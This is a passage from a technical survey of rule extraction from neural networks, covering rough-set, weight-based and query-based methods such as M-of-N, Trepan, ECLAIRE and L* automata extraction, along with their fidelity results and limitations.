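| Data set | Cases | Classes | Fidelity |
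|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu vowel sounds | 871 | 6 | 94.22% |
| Artificial points in a plane | 880 | 3 | 89.17% |
| Liver and gallbladder disorders | 536 | 4 | 74.88% |

The rules failed to reproduce the network's diagnosis for about a quarter of the patients in the medical test. The extraction method relies mainly on strong connections, so it works best on a network with few connections and large weights. Pal and colleagues extracted substantially worse rules from a network that had rough-set starting weights but ordinary backpropagation training, so the starting rules alone were not enough to make the trained network easy to describe. The rules were also substantially worse when the network had the genetic training but no rough-set rules. Ganivada and Pal (2011), in *A Novel Fuzzy Rough Granular Neural Network for Classification*, later derived the initial weights from fuzzy rough sets,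 which allow cases to be partly indiscernible.

### Replacing the decision column

Rules induced by rough sets describe a network only if the decision column contains the network's answers. Rules induced from a doctor's diagnoses describe the patients. Suppose a network diagnoses patient 5 as ill and is right about everyone else. In a table of its answers, all patients with high fever are ill, and fever alone has a quality of 1. The rules shrink to IF fever is normal THEN healthy, and IF fever is high or very high THEN ill. These rules misdiagnose patient 5, as the network does. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, distinguishes extracting rules *for* a network, where fidelity matters, from extracting them *using* a network, where accuracy matters.

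Replacing the column still doesn't determine which reduct to use. Units P and Q give the same answers for the eight patients, so their tables are identical and have the same three reducts. In a table of their answers to all 54 combinations, with history kept as one attribute, the only reduct for P would be fever and history, and the only reduct for Q would be fever and weight loss. The new rules therefore describe the network only for the cases in the eight-patient table.

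Fitting rules to a network's outputs can be useful even when the goal is accuracy. *NeuroRule* (2026), which evolves rule sets without using rough sets, found that rules fitted this way can generalize better than rules fitted to the original data. This is probably because they are less prone to fit noise in the data.

*REPROT* (Bello, Nápoles and colleagues, 2024) applies reducts to networks that detect objects in images. The program divides an image into patches and switches them on and off to find a reduct, which is a smallest set of patches with which the network still detects the object. Because *K* patches allow 2^K − 1 selections, the program examines only a sample of selections around the image. It then tests the explanation by giving the network only the chosen patches.

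The Inception-v3 network recognized an African elephant in one photograph with a score of 0.67. It also recognized the elephant from each of several reducts, one of which scored higher than the whole photograph. Bello and colleagues compared their patches with those that LIME ranked as most important. LIME explains a single answer by fitting a simple linear model to the network's answers for altered versions of the input. The reducts scored higher than LIME's patches, and the network sometimes missed the object when given only LIME's patches.

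This test checks the network directly, but it is weaker than MACIE's bound, which covers every possible value of the missing facts. Bello and colleagues test the network only with the missing patches switched off, so it might not detect the elephant if something else filled the rest of the picture.

### Rough sets on the inside of a network

A table can also have columns for a network's layers. In *Readable Twins of Unreadable Models*, Pancerz, Kulicki and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and recorded its layers' outputs for the training images. They grouped similar outputs into clusters and made a table with a column for each layer, listing the clusters for each image. From this table they drew a graph of how images move from cluster to cluster, and they call the graph a readable twin of the network.

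Each connection in the graph has a certainty and a covering. If 80 of the 100 images in cluster A go on to cluster B, the certainty is 0.8. If B receives 160 images in all, the covering is 80/160, or 0.5. A search program looks through the layers for paths on which both numbers are high.

The last column contains the correct digits, not the network's answers, so when the network misclassifies a 4 as a 9, the graph connects the network's internal values to 4. Pancerz and colleagues did not measure how often the graph and the network agree. Even a path with high certainty shows only that two clusters tend to occur together. No one changed the contents of a cluster to see whether the network's answer would change.

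*SEMTRA* (2026) measures agreement between its rules and the model they are meant to explain, a linear classifier that is right on 71.16 percent of test images. The classifier uses the 2,048 numbers that the image network ResNet-101 computes for each photograph in a collection covering 50 kinds of animals. *SEMTRA* translates these numbers into named attributes, such as "paws" and "stripes," with a linear formula. It selects 15 attributes, divides each into a few levels, and uses reducts to produce 54 rules with about four conditions each. One rule identifies a zebra by particular levels of "hunter," "water," "small," "jungle" and "yellow," without using "stripes."

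The rules describe the classifier poorly. They covered 86.40 percent of the test images, and on those they agreed with the classifier only 38.29 percent of the time, slightly less often than they agreed with the animals' correct labels (40.73 percent). If images without a matching rule count as failures, agreement with the classifier falls to about 33 percent.

As with the patients' temperatures, the results depended heavily on where the attributes were divided. *SEMTRA* uses a new method that prefers cuts where few cases lie. An older type of method, which considers only how well a cut separates the classes, raised agreement on covered images to 45.56 percent and covered slightly more images. Both tests used the same network and classifier.

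*SEMTRA* attributes the low agreement to the network, arguing that its internal features do not distinguish the animals clearly enough. The main evidence is that the method recovered known rules fairly well from an artificial data set, though not perfectly, even when the data had no noise. But the linear classifier uses features from the same network and is right about 71 percent of the time, while the rules are right on about 35 percent of all test images, so the features must contain much information that the rules lack. Most of the loss probably occurs when the method reduces 2,048 numbers to 15 named attributes and then to a few levels of each.

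## Reading rules from the weights

Rules made from a table depend on which cases it contains. A unit's weights and bias determine its output for every input, including inputs missing from the table, so rules derived from the weights could avoid this problem. MACIE used weights in this way, but only for one case at a time. Since the late 1980s, other researchers have tried to extract all of a unit's rules at once.

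### Searching for sufficient sets

Suppose a unit Z has six inputs, each 0 or 1:

| Input | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 6.2 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Unit Z has a bias of −10.9, so it fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold of 10.9. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Towell and Shavlik, uses a slightly larger version of this unit as an illustration.

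Subset search looks for every minimal set of inputs that makes Z fire whatever the other inputs are. No single input is enough, but three of the 15 pairs are: a and b (12.3), a and c (12.2), and b and c (12.1). The 29 larger sets that exceed the threshold each contain one of these pairs, so they add no new rules. Inputs d, e and f never matter, because even with a, all three bring the sum to only 9.4. The search returns three rules, which shorten to "2 of {a, b, c}". For on/off inputs, this rule is sound and complete.

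An input with a negative weight helps the unit fire when it is off, so it appears in rules with a NOT. If a rule leaves such an input out, the search must assume the worst case, that the input is on. Suppose B, C and D have weights of 2, E has a weight of −2, and the threshold is 3. The search finds four rules, such as IF B AND C AND NOT E, which shorten to "3 of {B, C, D, NOT E}". MACIE's bound uses the same reasoning, but with inputs of −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1.

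The number of sets is a problem. Six inputs have 64 subsets, and each additional input doubles that number. A clever search can skip most of the subsets, but it can't shorten the resulting list of rules. A unit with 20 weights of 1 and a threshold of 9.5 has 184,756 minimal sets, and each is a separate rule.

Practical versions of the search therefore stop early. Saito and Nakano, who published one of the first in 1988, allowed at most four conditions per rule. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) reports that they still obtained more than 400 rules for just one of a network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik's own version, SUBSET, limits the number of sets instead. For each unit, it looks for sets of positive weights that together exceed the threshold, then for sets of negative weights that would cancel each positive set, which it writes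 into the rule as exceptions. Stopping the first search early leaves out some rules, which makes the result incomplete, while stopping the second early leaves out some exceptions, which makes it unsound.

### KBANN and the M-of-N method

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's long lists of rules often contained a simple "M of these N" pattern. They designed a second method to look for that pattern directly and applied it to networks that were initially built from rules.

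KBANN, the program that builds these networks, gives each conclusion in a rule base its own unit. For the rule IF I AND J THEN C, the unit for C could receive weights of 4 from I and J and have a threshold of 6, so that it fires only when both are on. If a conclusion has several rules, each rule gets its own unit, and any one of these units can turn on the conclusion's unit. KBANN also adds many connections with very small weights, so that training can add conditions missing from the rules. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules. Backpropagation then changes the weights to fit a set of examples.

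After training, the M-of-N method goes through six steps, which are easy to follow on unit Z:

1. Cluster the weights. The method keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. Z's weights form the groups {6.2, 6.1, 6.0} and {1.2, 1.0, 1.0}.
2. Replace each weight by the average of its group, which gives 6.1 and about 1.07.
3. Drop the groups that cannot matter. The small weights add at most 3.2. One large weight plus 3.2 is still below 10.9, and two large weights exceed 10.9 without help, so the second group goes.
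4. Retrain the biases with the weights frozen, to repair any damage from the first three steps. Z needs no repair.
5. Write the unit as a rule: IF 6.1 × (number of a, b and c that are on) > 10.9 THEN Z.
6. Remove the arithmetic where possible. This leaves IF 2 of {a, b, c} THEN Z.

The last step can produce several rules. Towell and Shavlik's example is a unit that fires when 5.1 × (the number of B, C, D and E that are on) + 3.5 × (the number of X, Y and Z that are on) exceeds 10. The step replaces this sum with three rules, any of which makes the unit fire: "2 of {B, C, D, E}", "1 of {B, C, D, E} and 2 of {X, Y, Z}", or "X and Y and Z". If a unit would need more than five such rules, the method keeps the arithmetic.

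Because the method handles groups of weights instead of individual weights, the computation it needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections per unit, not exponentially. But the shortcuts can introduce errors. If Z's threshold were 12.15, the true sum for b and c alone (12.1) would be below it, but the averaged sum (12.2) would be above it. The rule "2 of {a, b, c}" would then be wrong in one of the 64 cases.

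A second, riskier test in step 3 removes a group if no training example needs it. The group may still matter for an input outside the training set, so the finished rules depend on the data as well as on the weights.

### Tests on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on two problems from molecular biology. In the first, the network had to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. The data consisted of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 nucleotides long. The network had 228 inputs, one for each of the four possible nucleotides at each position. The starting rules, taken from the biological literature, required such exact matches that they recognized none of the promoters.

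The second problem concerns splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 sequences of 60 nucleotides each, and 21 textbook rules, which were right 61 percent of the time.

On new promoter sequences, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the network and significantly more accurate than SUBSET's rules. They were also more accurate than three programs that learn or revise rules without a network. On splice junctions, they did about as well as the network and the two symbolic programs that could handle the problem, while SUBSET's rules again did much worse.

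Towell and Shavlik also measured the rules' fidelity on the training examples:

| | SUBSET, splice junctions | M-of-N, splice junctions | SUBSET, promoters | M-of-N, promoters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 86% | 93% | 87% | 99% |
| Where the network was right | 87% | 95% | 90% | 98% |
| Where the network was wrong | 38% | 31% | 24% | 10% |

(The 99 percent cannot be quite right, because no average of 98 and 10 percent exceeds 98.)

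The bottom row matters most for anyone who wants to find a network's mistakes. A sequence either is or isn't a promoter, so when the network is wrong and the rules disagree with it, the rules are right. On the training examples, the M-of-N rules therefore corrected about nine in ten of the network's errors about promoters. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to extraction working like pruning, removing many small weights that had adapted to accidents of the training data. This makes the rules better at identifying promoters but less accurate as a description of the network.

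The same thing happened on two artificial problems with 432 possible cases, where Towell and Shavlik knew the correct rules. They gave KBANN faulty versions of these rules and added training examples until every case was classified correctly. In all but one of the conditions where the network could learn the problem, the extracted M-of-N rules reached this point with fewer examples than the network did, so for some training set sizes the rules made no mistakes while the network still made some.

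For promoters, SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, while the 1993 paper prints only nine M-of-N rules, for a network with about 3,000 connections. One of them requires three matches out of five particular nucleotides near position −37, where the original rules required every nucleotide to match. Others still contain sums with positive and negative weights, and Towell and Shavlik called the set "somewhat murky". The rules showed that the network no longer used a group of starting rules about the twist of the DNA after training. A symbolic program given the same data also dropped those rules, which suggests that the finding reflects promoters themselves rather than the extraction method.

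A biologist can read the extracted rules because the units have names like "minus 35", which come from the starting rules. These names stay accurate only if training doesn't change what the units stand for. Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings were usually stable in their networks, but they warned that if a network lacks a concept the task requires, training may change the meaning of an existing unit to represent it. They limited the method to networks built from rules, since networks with random starting weights violate its assumptions.

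### Units that are partly on

Subset search and the M-of-N method both treat every unit as on or off. This is harmless for inputs such as "there is a T at this position", but Craven's objection about graded hidden units applies to both.

Suppose a and b are hidden units with an output of 0.6 each, and the other inputs to Z are 0. If we count any output above 0.5 as on, two of {a, b, c} are on, so Z should fire according to the rule. But the weighted sum is 0.6 × 6.2 + 0.6 × 6.1 = 7.38, which is below 10.9, so Z stays off. When a and b have the same output and the other inputs are 0, the rule is wrong for every shared output between 0.5 and about 0.89.

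The rule can also err in the other direction. If a is at 1 while b and c are at 0.4, only one of the three counts as on, yet the sum is 6.2 + 2.44 + 2.4 = 11.04 and Z fires. A rule that was sound and complete for on/off inputs is neither when the inputs are graded. In a network with several layers, such errors can pass from one layer's rules to the next.

Towell and Shavlik did not consider the assumption very restrictive, because units rarely take middle values if the activation function is made steeper. They made it steeper in step 4, while retraining the biases. But this changes the network, so the rules describe the changed version.

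Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* (1994), suggested two checks. Their method finds the ideal set of weights for a rule that lies closest to the unit's real weights. The first check is the misfit, which is the squared distance between the two sets divided by the squared size of the real weights. For Z and the ideal weights 6.1, 6.1, 6.1, 0, 0, 0, the misfit is 3.46/115.09, or about 3 percent, leaving out the bias. The second check is the size of the nonzero ideal weights. If they are small, the unit works in the middle of the logistic curve, where its output is graded and the on/off reading is unreliable. Both checks use only the weights, so the misfit for Z is 3 percent both for on/off inputs, where the rule is exact, and for inputs of 0.6, where it fails.

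### Changing the network to fit the rules

*Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*, by McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky, describes RuleNet, a network that deals with the mismatch by moving the weights. RuleNet learns to turn one string of four letters into another. Under a typical rule, if the first letter belongs to category W and the third to category Y, the network swaps the first two letters, writes "a" in third place and copies the fourth, which turns "abcd" into "baad". The network has to discover the categories as well as the rules.

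McMillan and colleagues worked out the form the weights must take for each rule of this type. To copy a letter from one place to another, for example, a block of weights must have ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Training starts with room for a single rule. After 500 to 5,000 passes through the examples, the program replaces the learned weights with the nearest set that corresponds exactly to a rule, makes room for another rule, and resumes training. *The Connectionist Scientist Game* compares this cycle to how a scientist forms, tests and refines a hypothesis.

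In one run, RuleNet had two rules after 8,000 passes, which covered 24.5 percent of the training examples. After 20,000 passes it had five, which covered all of the examples and matched the rules that had generated the data. Over 14 training sets, nearly every run that ended with full coverage recovered the original rules exactly, and the rest found equivalent ones. In a comparison on four rule sets, RuleNet was right on all of the new strings, while an ordinary network trained by backpropagation was right on between 7 and 35 percent.

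These problems suited RuleNet because rules of exactly the right form had produced the data. McMillan and colleagues also tried it on English sentences, where it had to identify, for instance, the boy as the one acting in "The boy broke the window". RuleNet found six rules that covered 97 percent of the 152 training sentences and gave the right answer for 84 percent of 1,307 new ones. The rules describe the network because the program has rebuilt the network around them, but they can't explain a network that someone else has already trained. Some later systems have the same limit because they build the rule form into training so that the rules can be read exactly from the weights.

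### Guarantees without retraining

In *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) wanted a guarantee for networks as they are. Their method puts the possible inputs in a partial order, which lets it skip many of them. In unit Z, for example, a has a larger weight than either b or c, so once we know that b and c together make Z fire, we also know that a and b will, and that a and c will.

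Garcez and colleagues proved that their method is sound and complete for what they call regular networks. Roughly, these are networks in which switching on a given input always pushes the output in the same direction. The small networks A and B, which both compute "at least two of three", have this property because all their weights are positive. Many trained networks lack it because an input can raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another.

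For those networks, the method splits the network into regular parts, extracts rules from each part and combines them. The combined rules are still sound, but D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (1998) state in an earlier report on the method that they had to give up completeness.

Graded units make this trade-off hard to avoid. Suppose we call any of the units a to f "on" only if its output is at least 0.9. To be sound, a rule must then hold when its conditions are at 0.9 and everything else is at 0. The sum is 11.07 for a and b and 10.98 for a and c, so those rules are still sound. For b and c it is 10.89, just under the threshold, so that rule needs an extra condition, such as d. The new rules never wrongly predict that Z fires, but they miss the case in which b and c are both at 1 and no other unit is on.

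Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997), in *Are Artificial Neural Networks Black Boxes?*, did not assume that units are either on or off. They proved that a network with one layer of logistic hidden units is equivalent to a set of fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Each hidden unit becomes one rule, and the unit's output is the degree to which the rule's condition holds. The network's output is the sum of the rules' conclusions, each multiplied by that degree.

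To split a hidden unit's condition into separate conditions on the inputs, Benítez and colleagues needed a new way of joining them, which they called "interactive or". It joins two degrees of truth, p and q, as follows:

p ∗ q = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

The formula works because joining the logistic function of u to the logistic function of v in this way gives the logistic function of u + v. The rules therefore give the network's exact output for every input, including graded ones. If Z is a logistic unit and a and b are both 0.6, the condition on a is true to degree 0.976 and the condition on b to degree 0.975. The inputs that are off contribute 0.5 each, which has no effect. The bias acts as a further condition, true only to degree 0.00002. Joining these values gives 0.03, which is Z's output.

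This rule is hard to put into words. Two conditions are almost fully true and the conclusion is almost fully false. The connective is also neither AND nor OR. It joins 0.9 and 0.9 to give about 0.99, 0.1 and 0.1 to give about 0.01, and 0.9 and 0.1 to give 0.5. There are as many rules as hidden units, and every rule mentions every input that the unit receives, so a reader who could not understand the weights gains little from the translation. Towell and Shavlik had already observed that extracted rules may differ from a unit unless they copy it and all its connections, as the fuzzy rules do.

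### Networks with many layers

El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on rule extraction and found that most of the methods suit networks with few layers. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) was an early attempt to extract rules from deeper networks. It runs the training examples through the network and records the output of every hidden unit. It then grows a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer, with tests such as "unit 3 is above 0.42". For each test, it grows another tree that predicts the result from the layer before, and it repeats this back to the inputs. Finally, it substitutes the trees' rules into one another until only input features remain, and deletes conditions and rules that are redundant or impossible.

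The thresholds improve on a fixed cutoff of 0.5 between on and off. For unit Z, a tree could learn a threshold near 0.9. But how active a has to be depends on how active b is, and a tree that tests one unit at a time can only approximate such a boundary in steps.

Substitution also takes a lot of computation. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and each condition has four alternative rules in the layer below, with three conditions each. Substituting them gives 4³ = 64 rules with up to nine conditions. If the next layer down is similar, each of the 64 becomes up to 4⁹ rules, for a total of nearly 17 million before any are deleted. The exponential growth that made subset search impractical for a single unit therefore recurs as layers are added.

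ECLAIRE, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik introduced in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), avoids the long chain. For each hidden layer separately, it learns rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's outputs. It then learns, directly from the input features, when each rule applies. Each layer takes only two steps however deep the network is, so the computation required no longer grows exponentially with depth. On six tasks, including breast cancer prognosis and particle detection, ECLAIRE's rule sets were more accurate and smaller than those of earlier methods, and it used far less computation.

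The drawback is that ECLAIRE ignores how one hidden layer produces the next. DeepRED follows the order of the layers, although its final rules no longer mention them. The literature classes both methods as weight-based, but they learn from recorded activity rather than from the weights themselves. Their rules may therefore fail on inputs unlike the examples, just as rules from a table may.

Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, and Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested more directly whether hidden units in deep networks have readable rules. Their method produces a range of M-of-N rules for a unit, from complex to simple, rather than a single rule, and compares how much accuracy is lost with each simplification. In the final layer, rules with as few as three of 128 units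 often matched an output more than 99 percent of the time. In the internal layers, however, Odense and d'Avila Garcez often found no rule that was both reasonably short and reasonably accurate. They concluded that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way of explaining a network's internal logic, though it can explain parts of one.

Recent work has mostly moved away from writing a rule for every unit. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the methods of the 1990s were made for small data sets such as Iris, a collection of 150 flowers. Its method, NeuroLogic, finds patterns of hidden activity that go with each class and uses them as the conditions of rules. It then connects these conditions to ranges of the input features or, in image networks, to visual concepts. A condition can cover many units at once, which suits networks that spread a feature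 over a whole layer. But connecting a pattern to a readable condition is a second approximation, and errors there can make a rule misleading even if the pattern predicts the network's answer well. Other researchers look for rules in the attention weights of transformers, which control how much one part of a text influences the processing of another.

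## Learning rules by querying the network

Query-based extraction uses only the network's outputs, so it isn't affected by hidden units with graded activations or concepts spread over many units. But someone has to choose which inputs to try, and the rules may be wrong about any input that wasn't tried.

### Growing a tree with Trepan

Trepan, Craven and Shavlik's tree-growing program, uses the network as an oracle: it submits an input and receives the network's class for it. Such a question is a membership query. Craven describes the procedure in detail:

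1. Trepan replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers.
2. It starts with a single node. Ordinary tree-learning programs have little data left for nodes near the bottom of the tree, but Trepan ensures a minimum number of cases at every node (10,000 in Craven's experiments). If too few training examples reach a node, Trepan makes up new cases that pass all the tests above it and queries the network about them.
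3. It expands the node with the highest value of (share of cases that reach the node) × (1 − fidelity at the node). A node that receives 10 percent of cases and agrees with the network on 70 percent of them scores 0.03. It goes before a node that receives 40 percent and agrees on 95 percent, which scores 0.02.
4. To choose a test for the node, Trepan finds the single condition that best separates the network's classes and tries to extend it to an M-of-N test. It can turn "2 of {x, y}" into "2 of {x, y, z}" or "3 of {x, y, z}", for example. It accepts an extension only if the change in how the test divides the cases is statistically significant.
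5. It stops expanding a node when almost all cases there belong to one class, and it stops altogether at a size limit, which Craven set at 31 tests. From the series of growing trees, it returns the one with the highest fidelity on examples it had set aside.

M-of-N tests can make a tree much smaller. "2 of {a, b, c}" takes one test, while a tree that checks one input at a time needs five.

Craven applied Trepan to six classification problems on which networks did better than ordinary decision trees. C4.5, the standard program he used for comparison, learns a tree directly from the data. Accuracy and fidelity are percentages on new examples, and the sizes are averages:

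| Problem | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Trepan tests | Trepan conditions | C4.5 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 93.1 | 90.4 | 94.1 | 9.0 | 70.5 | 153.3 |
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 83.2 | 74.6 | 96.0 | 10.7 | 24.4 | 15.5 |
| Stress in English words | 87.2 | 83.9 | 80.9 | 91.0 | 26.2 | 68.8 | 87.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 87.4 | 85.0 | 89.1 | 11.7 | 105.5 | 7.0 |
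| Telephone faults | 65.3 | 63.3 | 60.7 | 89.3 | 9.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 96.8 | 11.5 | 29.7 | 11.2 |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all six problems, and the difference was statistically significant on four. The trees therefore kept part of the networks' advantage. For telephone faults, Trepan used fewer than ten tests to describe ensembles of 20 networks, which had an average of 942 units in total.

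Counting tests makes the trees look simpler than they are, because one M-of-N test can contain many conditions. The promoter trees have about nine conditions per test, so a reader might find C4.5's seven single conditions easier to follow. Craven did not test the trees on readers.

Trepan also extracted a decision tree from a network that decides whether an elevator in a simulated building should stop at the next floor. The tree, which has four tests, agreed with the network in 89 to 92 percent of situations, depending on the traffic. Most disagreements occurred where the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally, so a single fidelity figure can make the tree look worse than it is.

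### The choice of queries

Suppose we want to describe network A, which fires when at least two of a, b and c are on, with a rule that mentions only a and b. Each of these two inputs is on half the time, independently of the other and of c. If c is on in 90 percent of cases, the best rule is IF a OR b THEN fire, with a fidelity of 95 percent. If c is on in only 10 percent of cases, the best rule is IF a AND b THEN fire, which also has a fidelity of 95 percent, while the OR rule's fidelity falls to 55 percent. The best short rule therefore depends on the mix of cases, even though the network stays the same.

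Trepan is designed to generate cases that resemble real ones. It records how often each value of a feature occurs in the training data, using a smooth curve for numerical features, and draws new values at those rates. Because it draws each feature separately, it can produce combinations that never occur in reality. To reduce this problem, Trepan makes new estimates at lower nodes of its tree from the training examples that reach them, and uses these estimates if they differ significantly from those higher up.

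Craven tested what this contributes by having Trepan draw all possible cases with equal probability instead. Fidelity fell on three of the six problems, most of all on telephone faults. But Craven measured fidelity on real cases, which favors queries that resemble them. When Trepan used only the training examples, fidelity fell for heart disease, word stress and promoters but rose for telephone faults. Craven attributes the rise to the telephone features depending on one another, so that drawing them separately gave misleading cases. The new estimates at lower nodes made almost no difference on any problem.

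Realistic queries are suitable for predicting what the network will do with ordinary cases, but less suitable for finding out what it does with unusual ones, such as the combinations of symptoms on which units P and Q differ.

*Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks* (Dancey, 2008) introduced ExTree, which creates new cases and queries the network about them. The trees it builds can be more accurate than trees learned directly from the data while keeping high fidelity to the network.

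*Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) instead judges rules by the model's answers on the training examples. To explain one case, Fidex starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition, such as x > 3, that most increases fidelity on those examples. FidexGlo uses Fidex to build a set of rules for the whole model. The possible thresholds come from a layer next to the inputs that rounds each input to one of a fixed number of levels, so the network's answer can change only at known points. To apply the method to image networks, the developers add such a layer, and the rules describe the modified network.

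FidexGlo's developers used it on ensembles and support vector machines (another kind of classifier) for three benchmark problems, and report that its fidelity, accuracy and rule complexity are competitive. They also obtained accurate rules for three image problems. But Fidex builds rules to reach a chosen level of fidelity on the training examples, and even a rule with 100 percent fidelity on those examples can have lower fidelity on other inputs.

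### Membership and equivalence queries

Exact learning, a framework that the computer scientist Dana Angluin developed in the 1980s, includes a step that Trepan lacks, a search for cases that the finished rules get wrong. The learning program still makes membership queries, but it can also ask whether a complete set of rules is right, which is called an equivalence query. The answer is either "yes" or a counterexample, a case on which the rules and the target disagree. The program uses the counterexample to correct the rules and then tries again. For some kinds of rules, such a program is certain to find an exact description after a manageable number of queries.

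A network can answer membership queries but cannot directly answer equivalence queries. Instead, the program usually draws random cases and compares the rules' output with the network's on each. Any disagreement is a counterexample. If the program finds none, it accepts the rules.

The number of cases follows from a short calculation. Suppose the rules disagree with the network on more than a share ε of cases. The probability that n random cases all miss the disagreement is then less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). To keep this below a small probability p, it is enough to take

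n = ln(1/p) / ε

The program may need many equivalence queries, and each is another chance to accept bad rules. To keep the total risk to at most 5 percent, the program can allow a 2.5 percent risk on the first query, half that on the second, and so on. With ε = 0.01, the first query needs ln(40)/0.01, or about 369 cases. Each later query needs about 69 more than the one before, so the tenth needs 993.

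If the program accepts a set of rules in this way, we can be 95 percent confident that the rules disagree with the network on at most 1 percent of cases. This holds for a network of any size or complexity. But it applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the sample, and it does not guarantee that the rules are sound or complete. Rules that are wrong on one case in a thousand have a 69 percent chance of passing the first query, and those errors could all concern the same rare disease.

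### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each symbol. Researchers have often tried to describe such networks with finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and a rule that gives the next state after each symbol. For example, an automaton that accepts strings with an even number of 1s needs only two states, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far".

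Angluin's L* algorithm learns finite automata with the two kinds of queries. It keeps a table with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each ending, and each cell records whether the target accepts the beginning followed by the ending. Beginnings with identical rows count as the same state. In the example, "1" and "111" have the same row, while "1" and "11" differ in the column for the empty ending, because the target rejects "1" and accepts "11". A counterexample supplies a new ending that separates beginnings the table had treated as the same.

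Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained recurrent network as the target. They answered equivalence queries with a search instead of random sampling. Their program divides the network's possible states into regions, builds a second automaton with one state for each region, and compares it with the automaton from L*. When the two automata conflict, the program runs the network on the strings involved. If the L* automaton is wrong, the program has found a counterexample. Otherwise, a region contains states that the network treats differently, and the program splits it.

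The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds from networks trained on each of the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small test problems. Merrill and Tsilivis later extracted faithful automata for all seven with a different method, state merging (*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, 2022).

Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages. For 36 of them, the program finished with an automaton for exactly the language the network had been trained on. In one case, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

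A harder test was balanced parentheses, where every opening parenthesis needs a matching closing one and letters may appear anywhere. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from two networks, allowing 400 seconds for each. With their search, the automata handled eight levels of nesting and agreed with the networks on 99.98 percent of the training strings. With random sampling, they handled only two and three levels and agreed on 87 and 94 percent. Random strings rarely contain deep, balanced nesting, so an automaton that handles only two or three levels passes most random tests.

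The search also found mistakes in networks that had seemed perfect. One network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, was right on all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the program found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. But the program could not describe this network well. When it ran out of time, its automaton had 134 states and an accuracy close to chance on the training strings.

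### Kolen's objection

Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, argued that finite automata extracted from recurrent networks can be illusory. The methods of the time divided the network's states into regions and treated each region as a state of an automaton. According to *Fool's Gold*, this can mislead because small differences between a network's states can grow as the network reads more symbols, and an observer who records only the region cannot see those differences.

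A counter illustrates both reasons. Suppose a network tracks nesting with a single number that starts at 1. An opening parenthesis halves the number and a closing one doubles it. The network accepts a string if the number ends at 1 and never exceeded 1 along the way.

If an observer puts all numbers below 0.003 in one region, then 1/512 (nine levels deep) and 1/1024 (ten levels deep) count as the same state. After nine closing parentheses, however, the first number has grown to 1 and the second only to 1/2, so the network accepts the first string and rejects the second. The counter has no fixed number of states, so an observer who divides the numbers more finely gets an automaton with more states. Such a network is realistic, since Wiles, Blair and Bodén show in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can learn languages that no finite automaton can process.

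Part of the objection doesn't apply to the method of Weiss and colleagues. L* separates two states only if the network gives different outputs when the same ending is added to the strings that lead to them, so every state in the automaton reflects a real difference in the network's behavior. The method uses the regions only to find counterexamples, and it checks each one on the network. A poor division into regions can therefore slow the search, but it can't add false states.

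The extracted automaton can still leave out states. Weiss and colleagues note that agreement between their two automata does not guarantee that either matches the network. For balanced parentheses, each counterexample typically added one more level of nesting to the automaton, so its limit of eight levels is not necessarily the network's limit. L* also uses only the network's outputs, so even an automaton that agrees with the network on every string would not show that the network has a separate internal state for each of the automaton's states.

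### Horn rules from language models

Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, applied exact learning to BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in blanks in text. They looked for Horn rules, which have at most one conclusion. A Horn rule can also rule out a combination, as in IF nurse AND male THEN false.

The standard algorithm for learning Horn rules may never stop if Horn rules cannot express the target, and they cannot express network A. Suppose we treat "fire" as a fourth attribute. Two possible cases are then that only a, b and fire are on, and that only a, c and fire are on. Any Horn rule that holds for two cases also holds for their overlap, which here is the case with only a and fire on. Network A never fires with only a on, so this case is impossible, but no correct set of Horn rules can exclude it.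 The algorithm can therefore keep adding a rule to exclude it and deleting that rule again.

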